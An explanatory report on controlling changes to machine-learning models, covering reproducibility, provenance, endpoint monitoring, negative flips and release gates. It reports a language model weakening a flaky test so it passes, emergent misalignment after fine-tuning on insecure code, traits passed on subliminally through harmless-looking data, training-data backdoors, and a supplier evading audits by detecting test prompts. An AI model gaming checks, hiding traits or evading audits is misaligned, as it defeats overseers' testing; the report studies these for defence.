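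Two widely used programs for running language models, vLLM and SGLang, have since adopted the approach. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* describes it as an option that may slow the service and lists the models on which the developers have validated it. The slowdown can affect everyone who shares a server. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) measured 931 tokens per second with 11 ordinary requests. When one of the 11 required a deterministic answer, all of them had to use the slower kernels, and the rate fell to about 415. The paper's own system generates all text in the ordinary way, then recomputes it in fixed-size blocks only for requests that need repeatable answers. If the results differ, the system goes back to the last matching token and continues from there.

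*CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the fast kernels and controls the batch size instead. The system processes each prompt alone, then pads every batch to one fixed size while generating the answers. In the paper's measurements, one step of generation for 32 requests took 19.4 milliseconds with ordinary kernels, 88.4 with batch-invariant ones and 32.6 with padding. Padding therefore produces repeatable answers much faster than batch-invariant kernels do, though still more slowly than ordinary generation.

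According to Zhao and colleagues, the guarantee holds only when the weights, sampling settings, hardware, software and division of the model among processors stay the same. Those are configuration items, so determinism depends on configuration control and cannot replace it. Yuan and colleagues instead calculate with 32-bit numbers. This removed nearly all the variation between their 12 set-ups, including those with different processors, but it needs more computation.

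Whether a company should pay for repeatability depends on the use. A draft rule for European drug manufacture would require deterministic output in critical applications, whereas someone writing marketing copy may prefer variety. Repeatability also helps investigators, who can rerun a bad report to find which input caused it. But if the company uses deterministic output only during approval tests, those tests cover a slightly different computation from the one its staff use every day. Repeatability also doesn't make output correct, since a deterministic model that gets a batch number wrong will repeat the error whenever it receives the same input.

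### Repeating the training

Training is harder to repeat exactly than inference. Thinking Machines Lab found no step in inference whose result depends on which part of the processor finishes first, but training can include one. A common method of calculating how the weights should change adds up contributions in whatever order they arrive, which can change the rounding. A version that avoids this needs 40 per cent more calculation. Each rounding difference alters the weights slightly, and the next step starts from the altered weights. Engineers also have to fix the seeds, the order of the data and the number of processors.

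The problem is greater in reinforcement learning, because the model trains on its own scored answers, so variation in inference also affects training. vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* describes a run in which the training and inference software produced bit-for-bit identical numbers. The model had 1.7 billion weights, which is small for a language model.

The manufacturer can keep an approved classifier in use by archiving the weights and copying them to every machine, even if it cannot repeat the training. It needs repeatable training if it wants to prove where the weights came from, in the way that a reproducible build ties a program to its source code. If an outside laboratory retrains the classifier from the declared photographs, code and seeds, on the same type of machine, and gets a file with the same hash, this is strong evidence that the declared inputs produced the approved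 weights.

If the hashes differ, the laboratory has learned little, because rounding alone could explain the difference. It can compare the accuracy of the two classifiers, but this is weaker evidence. Someone might have added training photographs that cause the classifier to accept any tablet with a certain small mark, and the two versions could still score the same on test photographs without the mark. Hardly anyone outside the companies that build the largest language models could afford the second training run that even this comparison requires.

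### Signatures and bills of materials

Most companies therefore rely on records of a model's origin. A model usually consists of several files, including the weights, a description of the model's structure and the table used to divide text into tokens. Signing software hashes each file and signs the list of hashes, so a customer can detect whether someone has altered, removed or added a file. The signature protects against a tampered copy on a download site, but it doesn't show that the signer trained the model on the declared data, tested it properly or knew of every flaw in it.

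A bill of materials for AI lists what went into a model, such as the earlier model it started from, the datasets, the software libraries and their licences. CycloneDX and SPDX, two standard formats for listing software components, both have fields for models and datasets. The list is most useful when a component turns out to be faulty. If the manufacturer discovers that a contractor labelled 3,000 photographs carelessly, it can look up which versions of the classifier used them instead of reconstructing this from memory and old e-mails.

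But the list is only a declaration by whoever wrote it. An entry may identify a dataset file exactly by its hash, but this does not prove that the training program read that file or that it read nothing else. A training service can provide stronger evidence by automatically signing a record of the data it loaded and the weights it wrote. The auditor then has to trust the service and its operators instead of the author of the list. This helps if the service is independent of the people who built the model, but much less if the same team runs both.

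### Models that a supplier runs

None of these checks helps a customer who never receives the files. Many companies use a language model through an endpoint, a network address that their software sends prompts to and receives answers from. The supplier holds the weights and can change them, along with most of the other items in the baseline, without changing the address.

Suppliers reduce the uncertainty by offering dated versions. A general name such as "latest" refers to whichever version the supplier currently recommends, while a dated name implies that the model will stay the same. The manufacturer should use the dated name for its batch reports. But Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* that customers have no practical way to verify that the model hasn't changed. A supplier may also keep the weights but change the inference software,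 the hardware or the number format, any of which can alter the answers.

Suppliers eventually retire dated versions too, usually with advance notice, and the customer then has to switch. If the supplier gives 60 days' notice and the manufacturer needs 90 days to test a replacement, the manufacturer would have to write its reports by hand for a month or use a model that it hasn't finished testing. Bradley notes that a regulated laboratory remains responsible for revalidation even when the supplier controls the timing, and recommends contracts that require advance notice and a description of each change. The manufacturer could instead run a model with published weights on its own servers. It would then control the files and the date of every change, but it would also have to maintain the servers.

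### Testing an endpoint from outside

A customer can look for silent changes by comparing samples of answers. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats this as a two-sample test, a standard statistical method for deciding whether two sets of data come from the same source. The customer collects one set of answers from the endpoint today and another from a reference, which may be the published weights or the same endpoint at an earlier date. Both sets must use the same sampling settings.

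For any two answers to the same prompt, the test counts the positions at which they have the same character. Call this count s, and let a and b stand for answers from the reference and the endpoint. The distance between the two sets is

average s(a, a′) + average s(b, b′) − 2 × average s(a, b)

If both sets come from the same model, the three averages are about equal and the distance is close to zero. Suppose two reference answers agree at 20 positions on average, two endpoint answers at 24, and a reference answer and an endpoint answer at 18. The distance is 20 + 24 − 2 × 18 = 8. To test whether chance could explain this, the customer mixes all the answers, splits them at random into two new sets and recalculates the distance, perhaps 1,000 times. If only three of the random splits give a distance of 8 or more, the endpoint has probably changed.

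In simulations with about ten answers to each of 25 prompts, the test detected changes such as quantization and further training with a median probability of 77.4 per cent. It was much less likely to detect a switch from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints that offered Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had published. Some endpoints differed from the published model as much as a different model would. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

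A difference does not prove that the answers were worse. On a set of programming tasks, the distance between two endpoints correlated only moderately with the difference in their accuracy. Gao and colleagues disclose that Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the nine suppliers tested, whose endpoints passed every test. They published their software, so others can repeat the comparison, although the 2024 endpoints have probably changed since.

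Frequent monitoring also produces more false alarms. If a test gives a false alarm 1 per cent of the time and a customer runs it every hour, it will give about 88 false alarms a year. The customer can set a stricter threshold, but then needs more answers to detect the same change, which raises the cost. Chauvin and colleagues estimate that running a version of Gao and colleagues' test with 50-token answers every hour would cost $146 a year for one model.

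Chauvin and colleagues reduced this cost to 14 cents by using more informative data. Some endpoints report the chosen token along with the probabilities of the most likely tokens. The researchers send the single letter "x", request one token and compare the average log probabilities reported in two periods. Averaging is necessary because rounding makes the figures fluctuate even when nothing has changed. In trials on altered copies of five small models, the method detected changes as small as a single step of further training. The researchers also monitored 189 endpoints from ten suppliers for over four months. At six of the suppliers they found 36 likely changes, at rates between 0.8 and 2.2 per endpoint per year. They could not tell whether a new model, new software or new hardware had caused them.

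Only 23 per cent of the endpoints that the group could reach through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many suppliers, reported probabilities. For the rest, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses prompts for which two tokens are almost tied as the first word of the answer. The group's software finds these by sending random prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keeping those that give more than one answer. Even a slight change to the model is likely to break the tie, so that one token appears nearly every time. The method costs about a thirtieth as much as earlier ones that also observe only the answers. The group found suitable prompts for most of the 131 endpoints it tried.

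This sensitivity means that a harmless software update can also trigger an alarm. An alarm is a reason to repeat the approval tests, but it does not show that the model would fail them. Nor does the absence of an alarm prove that the approved model wrote a particular batch report, because, as *DiFR* (2025) explains, comparisons like that of Gao and colleagues check only whether outputs are statistically consistent with a reference model. A dishonest supplier could also recognise the test prompts and send only those to the original model. Cryptographic proofs could in principle verify each answer, but Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 system that needed 41 minutes to prove one prediction by a small image model.

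### Anthropic's serving faults of 2025

In August and September 2025, three faults in the systems that run Anthropic's Claude models made some answers worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes the problems entirely to this infrastructure. If that is correct, checking a hash of the models' weights would not have detected the faults, because the weights had not changed.

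The first fault began on 5 August, when Anthropic's software started sending about 0.8 per cent of requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer texts. On 29 August a routine change to how the company distributed requests among its servers increased that share, which reached 16 per cent in the worst hour two days later. Some users were affected more than others because the software tended to send a user's later messages to the same wrong server.

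The second fault came from a wrong setting that Anthropic installed on 25 August. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so an English answer might contain a Thai word. The third arose when engineers rewrote the code that selects tokens. They removed a workaround from December 2024 because they believed they had fixed the underlying problem. The workaround had been hiding a fault in a fast, approximate search for the most probable tokens. The search sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

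Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic did not open an investigation until late in the month. The company had run benchmarks and released changes to small groups first. It says its evaluations missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, and that it had relied too much on noisy measurements. A fault that affects 0.8 per cent of requests would affect about eight questions in a test of 1,000. If it turned four correct answers into wrong ones, the score would fall by 0.4 percentage points, which is less than the standard error of about 1.3 points for a model that answers 80 per cent correctly.

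Privacy controls also limited engineers' access to the conversations where the faults had appeared. Anthropic has since replaced the approximate search with an exact one, added a check for unexpected characters, and developed evaluations that better distinguish working systems from broken ones. It also said it would run quality evaluations continuously on the servers that customers use, since a test on a correctly configured server cannot detect requests sent to the wrong one.

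## Can the effects of changing a model be predicted?

Engineers do an impact analysis of a change to a program by following links from the changed line to other parts of the code. This method doesn't give useful results for a learned model, so they have to measure the effects of the change instead.

### Tracing a change through a program

Suppose an engineer changes the function that measures the largest dark area on a tablet so that it ignores shadows at the rim. She looks for functions that call this one and for data that depend on its result. The decision function calls it, and the program that controls the ejector calls the decision function. The measured area also goes into a log used for a monthly report. The change can affect all of these. If she has found every dependency, it cannot affect anything else, such as the login screen.

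She can also use the trail to decide what to retest. If the program has 2,000 regression tests and a tool has recorded which functions each one runs, she might find that only 140 run any function on the trail. She reruns only those.

Tools can build the trail in two ways. Static analysis reads the source code without running it and includes every link that might occur, so it tends to list too many. Recording the program while it runs finds only links that do occur, but misses any that the recorded runs didn't use.

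Both methods can fail when parts of a program share state, meaning that they communicate through a common file, database or variable without calling each other. The rejection alarm depended on the 0.5 mm² limit in this way. Both methods can also miss timing faults. If the new function takes 12 milliseconds instead of 4, the signal to reject a defective tablet could reach the ejector after the tablet has passed. The tablet would then go on to packaging even though every line of code gives the right result. No call or variable connects the measuring function to a tablet's position on the belt, so engineers catch this fault by testing the whole line at full speed.

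### Why a training step has no boundary

An engineer can also trace dependencies in the classifier, but nearly every weight contributes to the score of every photograph, so a change to one weight could affect any verdict.

A toy classifier with two weights shows how this causes side effects. It scores a tablet by two measurements between 0 and 1, and rejects it if the score exceeds 0.5:

score = 0.8 × darkness + 0.3 × roughness

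A pale chip has darkness 0.2 and roughness 0.9. It scores 0.43, so the classifier wrongly accepts it. A training step on this photograph adds 0.3 times each measurement to the weight that multiplies it, so the weights become 0.86 and 0.57. The chip now scores about 0.69, and the classifier rejects it. But a sound tablet with an embossed logo, which has darkness 0.1 and roughness 0.8, goes from 0.32 to 0.54, so the classifier now rejects that too. The training photograph contained no logo, but both tablets have rough surfaces, so increasing the roughness weight raised both scores.

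With two weights, the engineer can calculate which tablets the new version will classify differently. The real classifier has millions of weights in successive layers. The photographs whose classifications change still form a definite set, but nobody can describe that set without running photographs through both versions.

In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, Sculley, Holt and colleagues (2015) sum up their experience at Google as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". They apply the principle to the model itself and to its input signals, training settings and data selection. If the distribution of one input changes, retraining may change how much weight the model gives to all the others.

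Even a correction to a model's input can do harm. Suppose the tablet camera has always given photographs a slight yellow tint and the supplier removes it in an update. The classifier was trained on tinted photographs, so its verdicts may get worse although the pictures are better. Sculley and colleagues note that compilers can find dependencies in code, but tools that do the same for data are far less common. They recommend labelling every data source so that software can find every model that uses it, and keeping a frozen copy of an unstable input until someone has tested the new version. These measures help identify the models a change can affect, but they don't predict which verdicts will change.

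The principle is a warning drawn from practice, and it is an exaggeration if taken literally. Most updates leave most verdicts unchanged, and a manufacturer can count the verdicts that change.

### Negative flips

Suppose the manufacturer runs an old and a new classifier on the same 10,000 labelled tablets. The old one makes 500 errors. The new one corrects 250 of them but makes 200 errors of its own:

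| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 9,300 | 200 | 9,500 |
| Old version wrong | 250 | 250 | 500 |
| Total | 9,550 | 450 | 10,000 |

The update raises accuracy from 95.0 to 95.5 per cent, so a release rule based only on accuracy would accept it. But the new version misjudges 200 tablets that the old version judged correctly. These new errors are called negative flips, and the 250 corrected tablets are called positive flips.

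The 200 new errors may matter more than the 250 old ones. If the old errors were mostly sound tablets that were thrown away, and the new ones are cracked tablets that go to patients, the new classifier is more dangerous even though it is more accurate. People may also have adapted to the old version. For instance, if it never missed a crack, the manufacturer may have stopped checking for cracks by hand.

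*Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) defines the negative flip rate as the share of all cases that flip, which is 2 per cent here. Other researchers divide by the cases that the old version got right, which gives 2.1 per cent. The two rates differ much more when the old version is often wrong. The paper also compares the negative flip rate with the rate expected if the two versions erred independently. The new classifier errs on 4.5 per cent of all tablets, so independent errors would produce about 428 flips among the 9,500 tablets that the old version got right. The actual number, 200, is 47 per cent of that.

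Flips occur even when a model's makers have not tried to change anything. Yan and colleagues compared two copies of an image classifier that differed only in their random starting weights. Each was right on 78.3 per cent of the test images, but the two differed on 10.4 per cent. If the differences split evenly, replacing one copy with the other would cause negative flips, where a right answer becomes wrong, on 5.2 per cent of images without changing the accuracy.

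### Training a model to keep its correct answers

Makers can reduce flips by training the new model to imitate the old one where the old one was right. Yan and colleagues call their version focal distillation. For each training example, the program minimises

error on the label + λ × (α + β × c) × distance from the old model's output

Here c is 1 if the old model got the example right and 0 if it didn't. The number λ sets the overall weight of imitation, α applies to every example, and β adds weight to those the old model got right. In a test with two training runs of the same small network, negative flips fell from 6.44 to 2.35 per cent of images, while the error rate rose slightly from 30.29 to 30.47 per cent. If flips fell by the same proportion on the tablet line, about 73 of the 200 would remain.

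Averaging the outputs of many separately trained networks cut flips further, to 1.70 per cent, and also lowered the error rate. But the combined model had 187 million weights instead of 12 million, and each of its networks had to process every image.

Flips are harder to avoid when the new model must learn extra categories, as the tablet classifier would if the manufacturer asked it to tell chips from cracks. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (Ricci, Biondi and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that gives the new categories an artificial bonus during training and removes it afterwards, which leaves the old categories a wider margin. On a large image collection, one form of the method reduced flips from 9.15 to 6.09 per cent with almost no change in overall error. Two-thirds of the flips remained, and the method requires the manufacturer to train an additional new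 model as a teacher.

For language models, *MUSCLE* (2024) describes adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that the maker trains for a particular task to bring the new model closer to the old one. The adapters reduced negative flips by 40 per cent on multiple-choice questions and by 27 per cent on summaries. *RAGFlip* (2026) cites another approach, which uses weights between the old and new values. All these methods require access to the weights, so a customer with access only through a supplier's endpoint can't use them.

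### Flips in language models

Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, tested three successive OpenAI models, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on 900 items covering graduate-level knowledge, olympiad mathematics and following instructions. Because the models' answers vary between attempts, they ran each item 50 times per model. They counted an item as reliably worse if its success rate fell by at least 20 percentage points and a statistical test indicated that the drop was unlikely to be due to chance.

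When three upgrades were compared on three tests, the average score rose in six of the nine comparisons, but in those six between 4.4 and 8.3 per cent of the items became reliably worse. In the largest improvement, the mathematics score rose by 7.3 points while 6 per cent of the problems got worse. A customer who asked each question only once would have learned little about which items had got worse. Single runs drawn from the same data contained 175 changes from right to wrong, and only 87 of those were on items that had reliably got worse.

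Part of the damage depended on how strictly the customer reads the answers. Between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the score for following instructions fell by 3.9 points under strict marking but by only 0.04 points when the marking program tolerated differences in format. A manager reading a batch report might not notice a change in format, but a database that expects the batch number on the first line would reject a report that put it elsewhere. Xu and Wu chose tests on which the models sometimes fail, so their percentages would probably be lower on easy, routine work, and they cover only one supplier.

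Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, looked for warning signs of individual flips in open models with 7 to 9 billion weights. When Qwen3 replaced Qwen2.5, accuracy on a multiple-choice test rose by 2.1 percentage points, but the new model wrongly answered 365 of the 1,245 questions that the old one had got right. That is 29 per cent of those questions, or 12 per cent of all 3,000 by Yan and colleagues' definition. Some of the old model's correct answers to those 365 questions may have been lucky guesses, because the models had to choose an option without working through the question. On school mathematics, where the models wrote out their reasoning, the new model wrongly answered only 31 of the 1,196 questions that the old one had got right.

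The best warning sign on the multiple-choice test was low confidence in the new model's answer. Given one question that had flipped and one that hadn't, this sign ranked the flipped one as riskier 82 to 85 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. But that figure covers only questions the old model got right, and in daily use nobody knows which those are. Across all questions, it fell to between 59 and 63 per cent. On harder mathematics and on programming, comparing the probabilities the two versions assigned to the same text often worked better, but no sign was best everywhere.

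Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest 10 per cent of requests back to the old model. Accuracy fell by 0.3 points in one trial, did not change in another and rose by 1.8 points in the third. The third trial used 164 programming problems, so the gain amounts to about three problems. Using the old model repairs some flips but also brings back errors that the new model had corrected.

### Narrow training with broad effects

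In all of these comparisons, the testers knew which abilities to examine. Fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, can also change behaviour that nobody thought to test. Betley, Warncke and colleagues reported one such case in 2025, and *Nature* published a journal version, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, in January 2026.

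Researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on examples of computer code with security holes. According to Nature Asia's *人工知能* (2026), the publisher's summary in Japanese, the original model rarely wrote insecure code, while the fine-tuned model, as expected, did so more than 80 per cent of the time. But the fine-tuned model also gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20 per cent of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, compared with none for the original. Some answers included the claim that artificial intelligence should enslave humanity. The researchers call this emergent misalignment and found it in other models too. According to Nature Asia, it remains unclear how the behaviour spreads from one task to another.

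The 20 per cent is for questions the researchers selected, so it is not the rate in ordinary conversation. For change control, the exact rate matters less than the fact that the training changed answers on an unrelated subject. A reviewer who read the training examples could have found the security holes and predicted insecure code, but would have had no reason to ask the model for its views on humanity. Inspecting the data can therefore justify rejecting a change, but it cannot establish how far an accepted change will reach.

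Later work suggests that the spread follows a pattern. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, prepared harmful answers on medicine, finance and sport, with each subject covered in advice, tutoring, critique and summaries. They fine-tuned a model on one of the 12 combinations and tested it on all of them. Harmful behaviour spread more easily to the same kind of task on a new subject than to a new kind of task on the same subject. So a model trained to give bad medical advice was more likely to give bad financial advice than to write bad medical summaries.

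Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing a text, could help predict before fine-tuning how the model would behave on particular questions afterwards. Results like these can help a maker decide where to test first. But they come from models that researchers deliberately trained on harmful answers, and may not carry over to models trained on data with a few careless mistakes.

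The effects of repairs also spread. Askin and colleagues found that good examples from almost any of the 12 combinations reduced harmful answers to nearly zero across the board, although *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) questions how robust both the effect and its reversal are. Such a repair is itself a change with no clear boundary, so it needs the same tests.

### Traits in data that looks harmless

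An inspector could have found something wrong in the insecure code, but Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model can also pick up a trait from data in which a reader finds nothing wrong. They call this effect subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment and repeats it on open models.

Cloud and colleagues found that a model can acquire another model's traits from training data that never mentions them. In one experiment, a model called the teacher receives a system prompt describing it as loving cats, then continues lists of three-digit numbers. Software removes every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators, and a second model, the student, trains on the roughly 10,000 that remain. When later asked for its favourite animal, the student may name cats far more often than before, even though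 it never received the prompt. Students could also inherit harmful behaviour from a misaligned teacher in this way.

The effect is real but may be fragile. In one of Nief and colleagues' trials, the share of answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9 to 50.4 per cent, but only when training and testing used the same system prompt. When the test had no prompt, the share was about 13 per cent. The effect also varied with the size of the adapter they trained, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights instead. Cloud and colleagues had found the effect in OpenAI's models using the company's fine-tuning service. OpenAI does not publish how that service trains models, so outsiders cannot tell whether the same limits apply there.

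In an experiment by Askin and colleagues, the student wrote its own answers to harmless prompts, and a misaligned teacher supplied only the probability it would have given each word. The student still became misaligned, more strongly than when it trained on text the teacher had written. Askin and colleagues also trained adapters, so their result does not refute Nief and colleagues' result for full training. But it does show that reading the training text carefully is not enough to predict the effects of training, because the harmful influence came from the teacher's probabilities.

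Suppose the manufacturer wants its report-writing model to follow a new template and has another language model generate 5,000 sample reports for training. A reviewer could read all 5,000, find every one correct and still miss a trait that they pass on from the generating model to the one being trained. The change record should therefore identify the generating model, its version and its system prompt, and someone should test that model as well.

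### Small adapters and targeted edits

If engineers cannot trace a change, they can try to make it small. The most common method is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and trains an adapter. For a table of weights W₀, the model uses

W = W₀ + (α/r) × B × A

where B and A are two narrow tables, r is their width, called the rank, and α sets the size of the change. (This α is unrelated to the one in focal distillation.) A table with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million weights. An adapter of rank 8 for that table has 65,536, or 0.4 per cent as many, and one of rank 1 has 8,192.

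An adapter limits what technicians have to store and check. If they keep it as a separate file, they can easily undo a bad change by removing it, which restores the original model exactly. But an adapter does not confine the effects of a change while it is in use, because it alters the weights used for every input. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) cites experiments in which a single rank-1 adapter was enough to make a model broadly misaligned. Subliminal learning even appeared with adapters but not with full training, although adapters make a smaller change.

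Targeted editing aims to change only the part of a model that performs a given task. *Beyond Learning* (2026) proposes transplanting inner layers to restore abilities that a model lost in an update. This assumes that each task relies mainly on a few layers. Even where that is true, other inputs pass through the same layers, so the maker would still have to test other tasks after the transplant.

Nief and colleagues traced one effect mostly to a single word by switching the adapter on or off for each word the model processed. Most of the subliminal preference remained when the adapter was on only at the word "Qwen" in the system prompt, and the preference almost disappeared when the adapter was on everywhere except that word. However, they already knew which preference to look for, and an engineer reviewing a new version usually doesn't.

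### Comparing the insides of two versions

Model diffing is an attempt to identify what changed between two versions of a model. It is named after "diff", the programmers' tool for listing the lines that differ between two versions of a file. Subtracting one version's weights from the other's would give only millions of small numbers, so researchers compare activations instead.

A crosscoder is one tool for comparing two versions of a model. It learns a shared dictionary of patterns that can rebuild both versions' activations on the same texts. Each entry has one form for the old version and one for the new. If the old version's form is close to zero, the entry may represent something that the new version has learned. A researcher reads the texts that activate the entry most strongly and tries to name it, for example as "risky financial advice". To check the name, the researcher can strengthen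 the pattern and see whether the model's answers change to match.

The method can make a concept that both versions share look new. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) identifies two ways this can happen. Training rewards a crosscoder for using few patterns, which can shrink the old version's form of a concept to zero even though the old version uses it. The crosscoder may also assign a concept to the new version alone when the old one represents it by a combination of other entries.

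Narrow fine-tuning changes a model only slightly, and earlier crosscoders tended to miss the changes. In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) adapted the training to favour patterns that differ between versions. They tested the tool on ten deliberately altered models with 1 to 9 billion weights. Researchers had taught some of these models false facts and induced emergent misalignment or subliminal learning in others. The tool found patterns that caused the altered behaviour, and the team could use those patterns to reduce it. The tool did better than comparable dictionary methods and about as well as the other methods they tried.

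This is the best evidence so far that engineers can detect a hidden change without guessing the right test question. But each of the ten models contained a known alteration, so the researchers could tell when they had found it. An ordinary update may contain hundreds of changes, and nobody has a list of them to check the results against. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) applies the method to models from different companies, using web pages and chat conversations as the texts. Such a comparison might miss a change that appears only when a model writes about rejected tablets.

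A crosscoder may find no differences between two versions of the classifier even when they differ, because its dictionary may have no entry for the change. A programmer's diff does not have this problem, since it shows no differences between two versions of the tablet rule only if the files are identical.

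## How does a release gate judge a program, and how can it judge a model?

Nobody can list in advance which of a classifier's outputs will change after retraining, so its developers have to decide from test results whether to release it. Developers also test ordinary programs before release, but each test has one right answer, and a single wrong answer can stop the release.

### Exact answers for a program

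When an engineer lowers the tablet rule's limit from 0.5 to 0.4 mm², she submits the edit as a commit (a recorded set of changes). The continuous-integration service then builds and tests the program. If the build fails or any required test gives the wrong result, the service marks the commit as failed and blocks it. The process may take only minutes, so the engineer learns of a mistake while she still remembers the edit.

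The verdict is only as reliable as the tests, so many teams measure code coverage, the share of a program's lines that the tests run. Low coverage is a clear warning, since a line that no test runs could contain any error, but high coverage is weaker evidence that the program is correct. Suppose the tests use one speck of 0.2 mm² and another of 0.6 mm². They run the line that accepts a tablet and the line that rejects one, so coverage is 100 per cent. But they would also pass if the engineer had forgotten to change the limit, because 0.2 is below both the old and new limits and 0.6 is above both. Coverage also can't reveal missing code, such as the instructions that nobody wrote for pale chips.

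Mutation testing is a more direct check. A tool puts small errors into copies of the program, for example by changing "greater than" to "less than", and counts how many of the errors make a test fail. If the tests still pass on a copy with the wrong limit, the engineer knows she needs a test between 0.4 and 0.5 mm².

The makers of the classifier learn almost nothing from coverage. The code that runs the model mostly multiplies and adds numbers, and processing a single photograph may execute nearly all of it. The behaviour they want to test comes from the weights, and no tool can mark a weight as "covered" in a way that would show which tablets the classifier handles correctly.

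### Flaky tests and staged release

Engineers call a test flaky if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails on identical code. *FlakyGuard* (Li, Behrang and colleagues, 2025) describes a flaky test at Uber that checked whether the program called a certain update function. The function ran in the background, and on a busy server the test sometimes ended before the call happened and failed even though the program was correct.

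The right repair was to make the test wait. But a language model given only the test's own code relaxed the check so that the test would pass even if the program never called the function. This would have stopped the random failures, but the test could no longer have caught the fault it was written to detect. FlakyGuard instead runs a suspect test 1,000 times to reproduce the failure, then gives the model the relevant parts of the program. Over six months it produced fixes for 47.6 per cent of the flaky tests it could reproduce, and developers accepted 51.8 per cent of those fixes, so about a quarter of these tests received an accepted repair.

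*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) cites research that attributes 2 to 16 per cent of test failures in large projects to flakiness. Even rare flakiness causes trouble in a large test suite. If each of 2,000 tests fails at random once in 1,000 runs, the chance that at least one fails on a good commit is about 86 per cent. Teams often rerun a failed test and accept a pass, which can hide real but intermittent faults. If a timing error makes a test fail in 10 per cent of runs, and the gate allows one rerun, the error will block the release only 1 per cent of the time.

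After a program passes the gate, a staged release, such as the manufacturer's trial on one inspection machine, can reveal crashes that the tests missed. If a fault crashes the program on one tablet in 50,000 and the machine inspects 200,000 tablets in a shift, technicians will see about four crashes in the first shift.

Staged release is worse at catching wrong verdicts than crashes, because a crash stops the line but nobody at the machine notices when the classifier accepts a cracked tablet. The manufacturer can run the new classifier in shadow mode, where it receives the same photographs as the old one but doesn't control the ejector. Experts then examine the tablets on which the two versions disagree.

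### How many labels a statistical gate needs

Every version of the classifier will make some errors, so a gate can't require every answer to be right, but it can require a minimum accuracy, say 95 per cent. Accuracy on a test set is only an estimate of accuracy on the line, though, and a lucky sample could let a bad model through. Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues (2019), in *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci*, calculate how many labelled examples a gate needs to keep that risk below a chosen level.

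The user chooses two numbers. The tolerance ε is the largest error in the estimate that the user will accept, and δ is the largest acceptable probability of exceeding it. If the n test photographs are independent random draws from the tablets that the classifier will inspect, a result called Hoeffding's inequality gives

P(measured accuracy − true accuracy > ε) ≤ e^(−2nε²)

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for n gives

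n = ln(1/δ) / (2ε²)

For a tolerance of one percentage point and a risk of one in 10,000, ε is 0.01 and δ is 0.0001. The natural logarithm of 10,000 is about 9.21, and dividing it by 0.0002 gives about 46,000 labelled photographs. Halving ε quadruples this number, while making δ ten times smaller adds only about 11,500. The formula covers errors in one direction, such as an estimate that is too high. *Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter* (Hubis, Wu and Zhang, 2019) covers both directions by replacing 1/δ with 2/δ, which raises the number to about 49,500.

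The tolerance also affects the verdict. Suppose the manufacturer requires 95 per cent accuracy and the new classifier scores 95.5 per cent. With a tolerance of one point, the true figure could be anywhere from 94.5 to 96.5 per cent, so it is uncertain whether the classifier meets the requirement. Renggli and colleagues let the user decide in advance how the gate handles uncertain results. In one mode the gate rejects them, so this classifier would need a score above 96 per cent to pass. In the other mode the gate accepts them and rejects only scores below 94 per cent. The first mode suits the tablet line, where a bad release does more harm than a delay.

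The calculation above covers only one version. If the manufacturer tests 32 versions on the same photographs and accepts a risk of one in 10,000 for each, the total risk could reach 32 in 10,000. To keep the total at one in 10,000, the manufacturer must limit the risk for each version to 1/32 of that. The logarithm then becomes ln(320,000), or about 12.68, and the test set grows to about 63,000 photographs, a modest increase for 31 more versions. This calculation is valid only if the developers never see the results, since they could otherwise adapt a new version to the test set.

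### How feedback wears out a test set

Suppose developers build 100 versions of the classifier, each correct on 95 per cent of tablets, and the versions' errors are unrelated. They test each version on the same 1,000 photographs. Chance alone spreads the scores with a standard deviation of about 0.7 points, and the best of the 100 will typically score about 96.7 per cent. If the developers keep that version, they will believe they have gained 1.7 points, but it will be no better than the others on the production line. This can happen without any cheating, because each time developers keep a change that scored well, they select partly for a good match with those particular photographs.

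A gate reveals less than a score, since it shows developers only "pass" or "fail". Renggli and colleagues assume that the developers' next version depends only on their first version and the verdicts so far. After 32 versions there are at most 2³² possible sequences of verdicts, or about 4.3 billion. The guarantee must hold for any version the developers might build after any of these sequences, so the gate divides δ by 2³² instead of 32:

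n = (32 × ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2ε²)

With the same ε and δ, this gives about 157,000 photographs. The number of sequences doubles with each version, but the formula uses its logarithm, so each extra version adds only about 3,500.

| What the test set must support | Labelled photographs |
|---|---|
| One version | about 46,000 |
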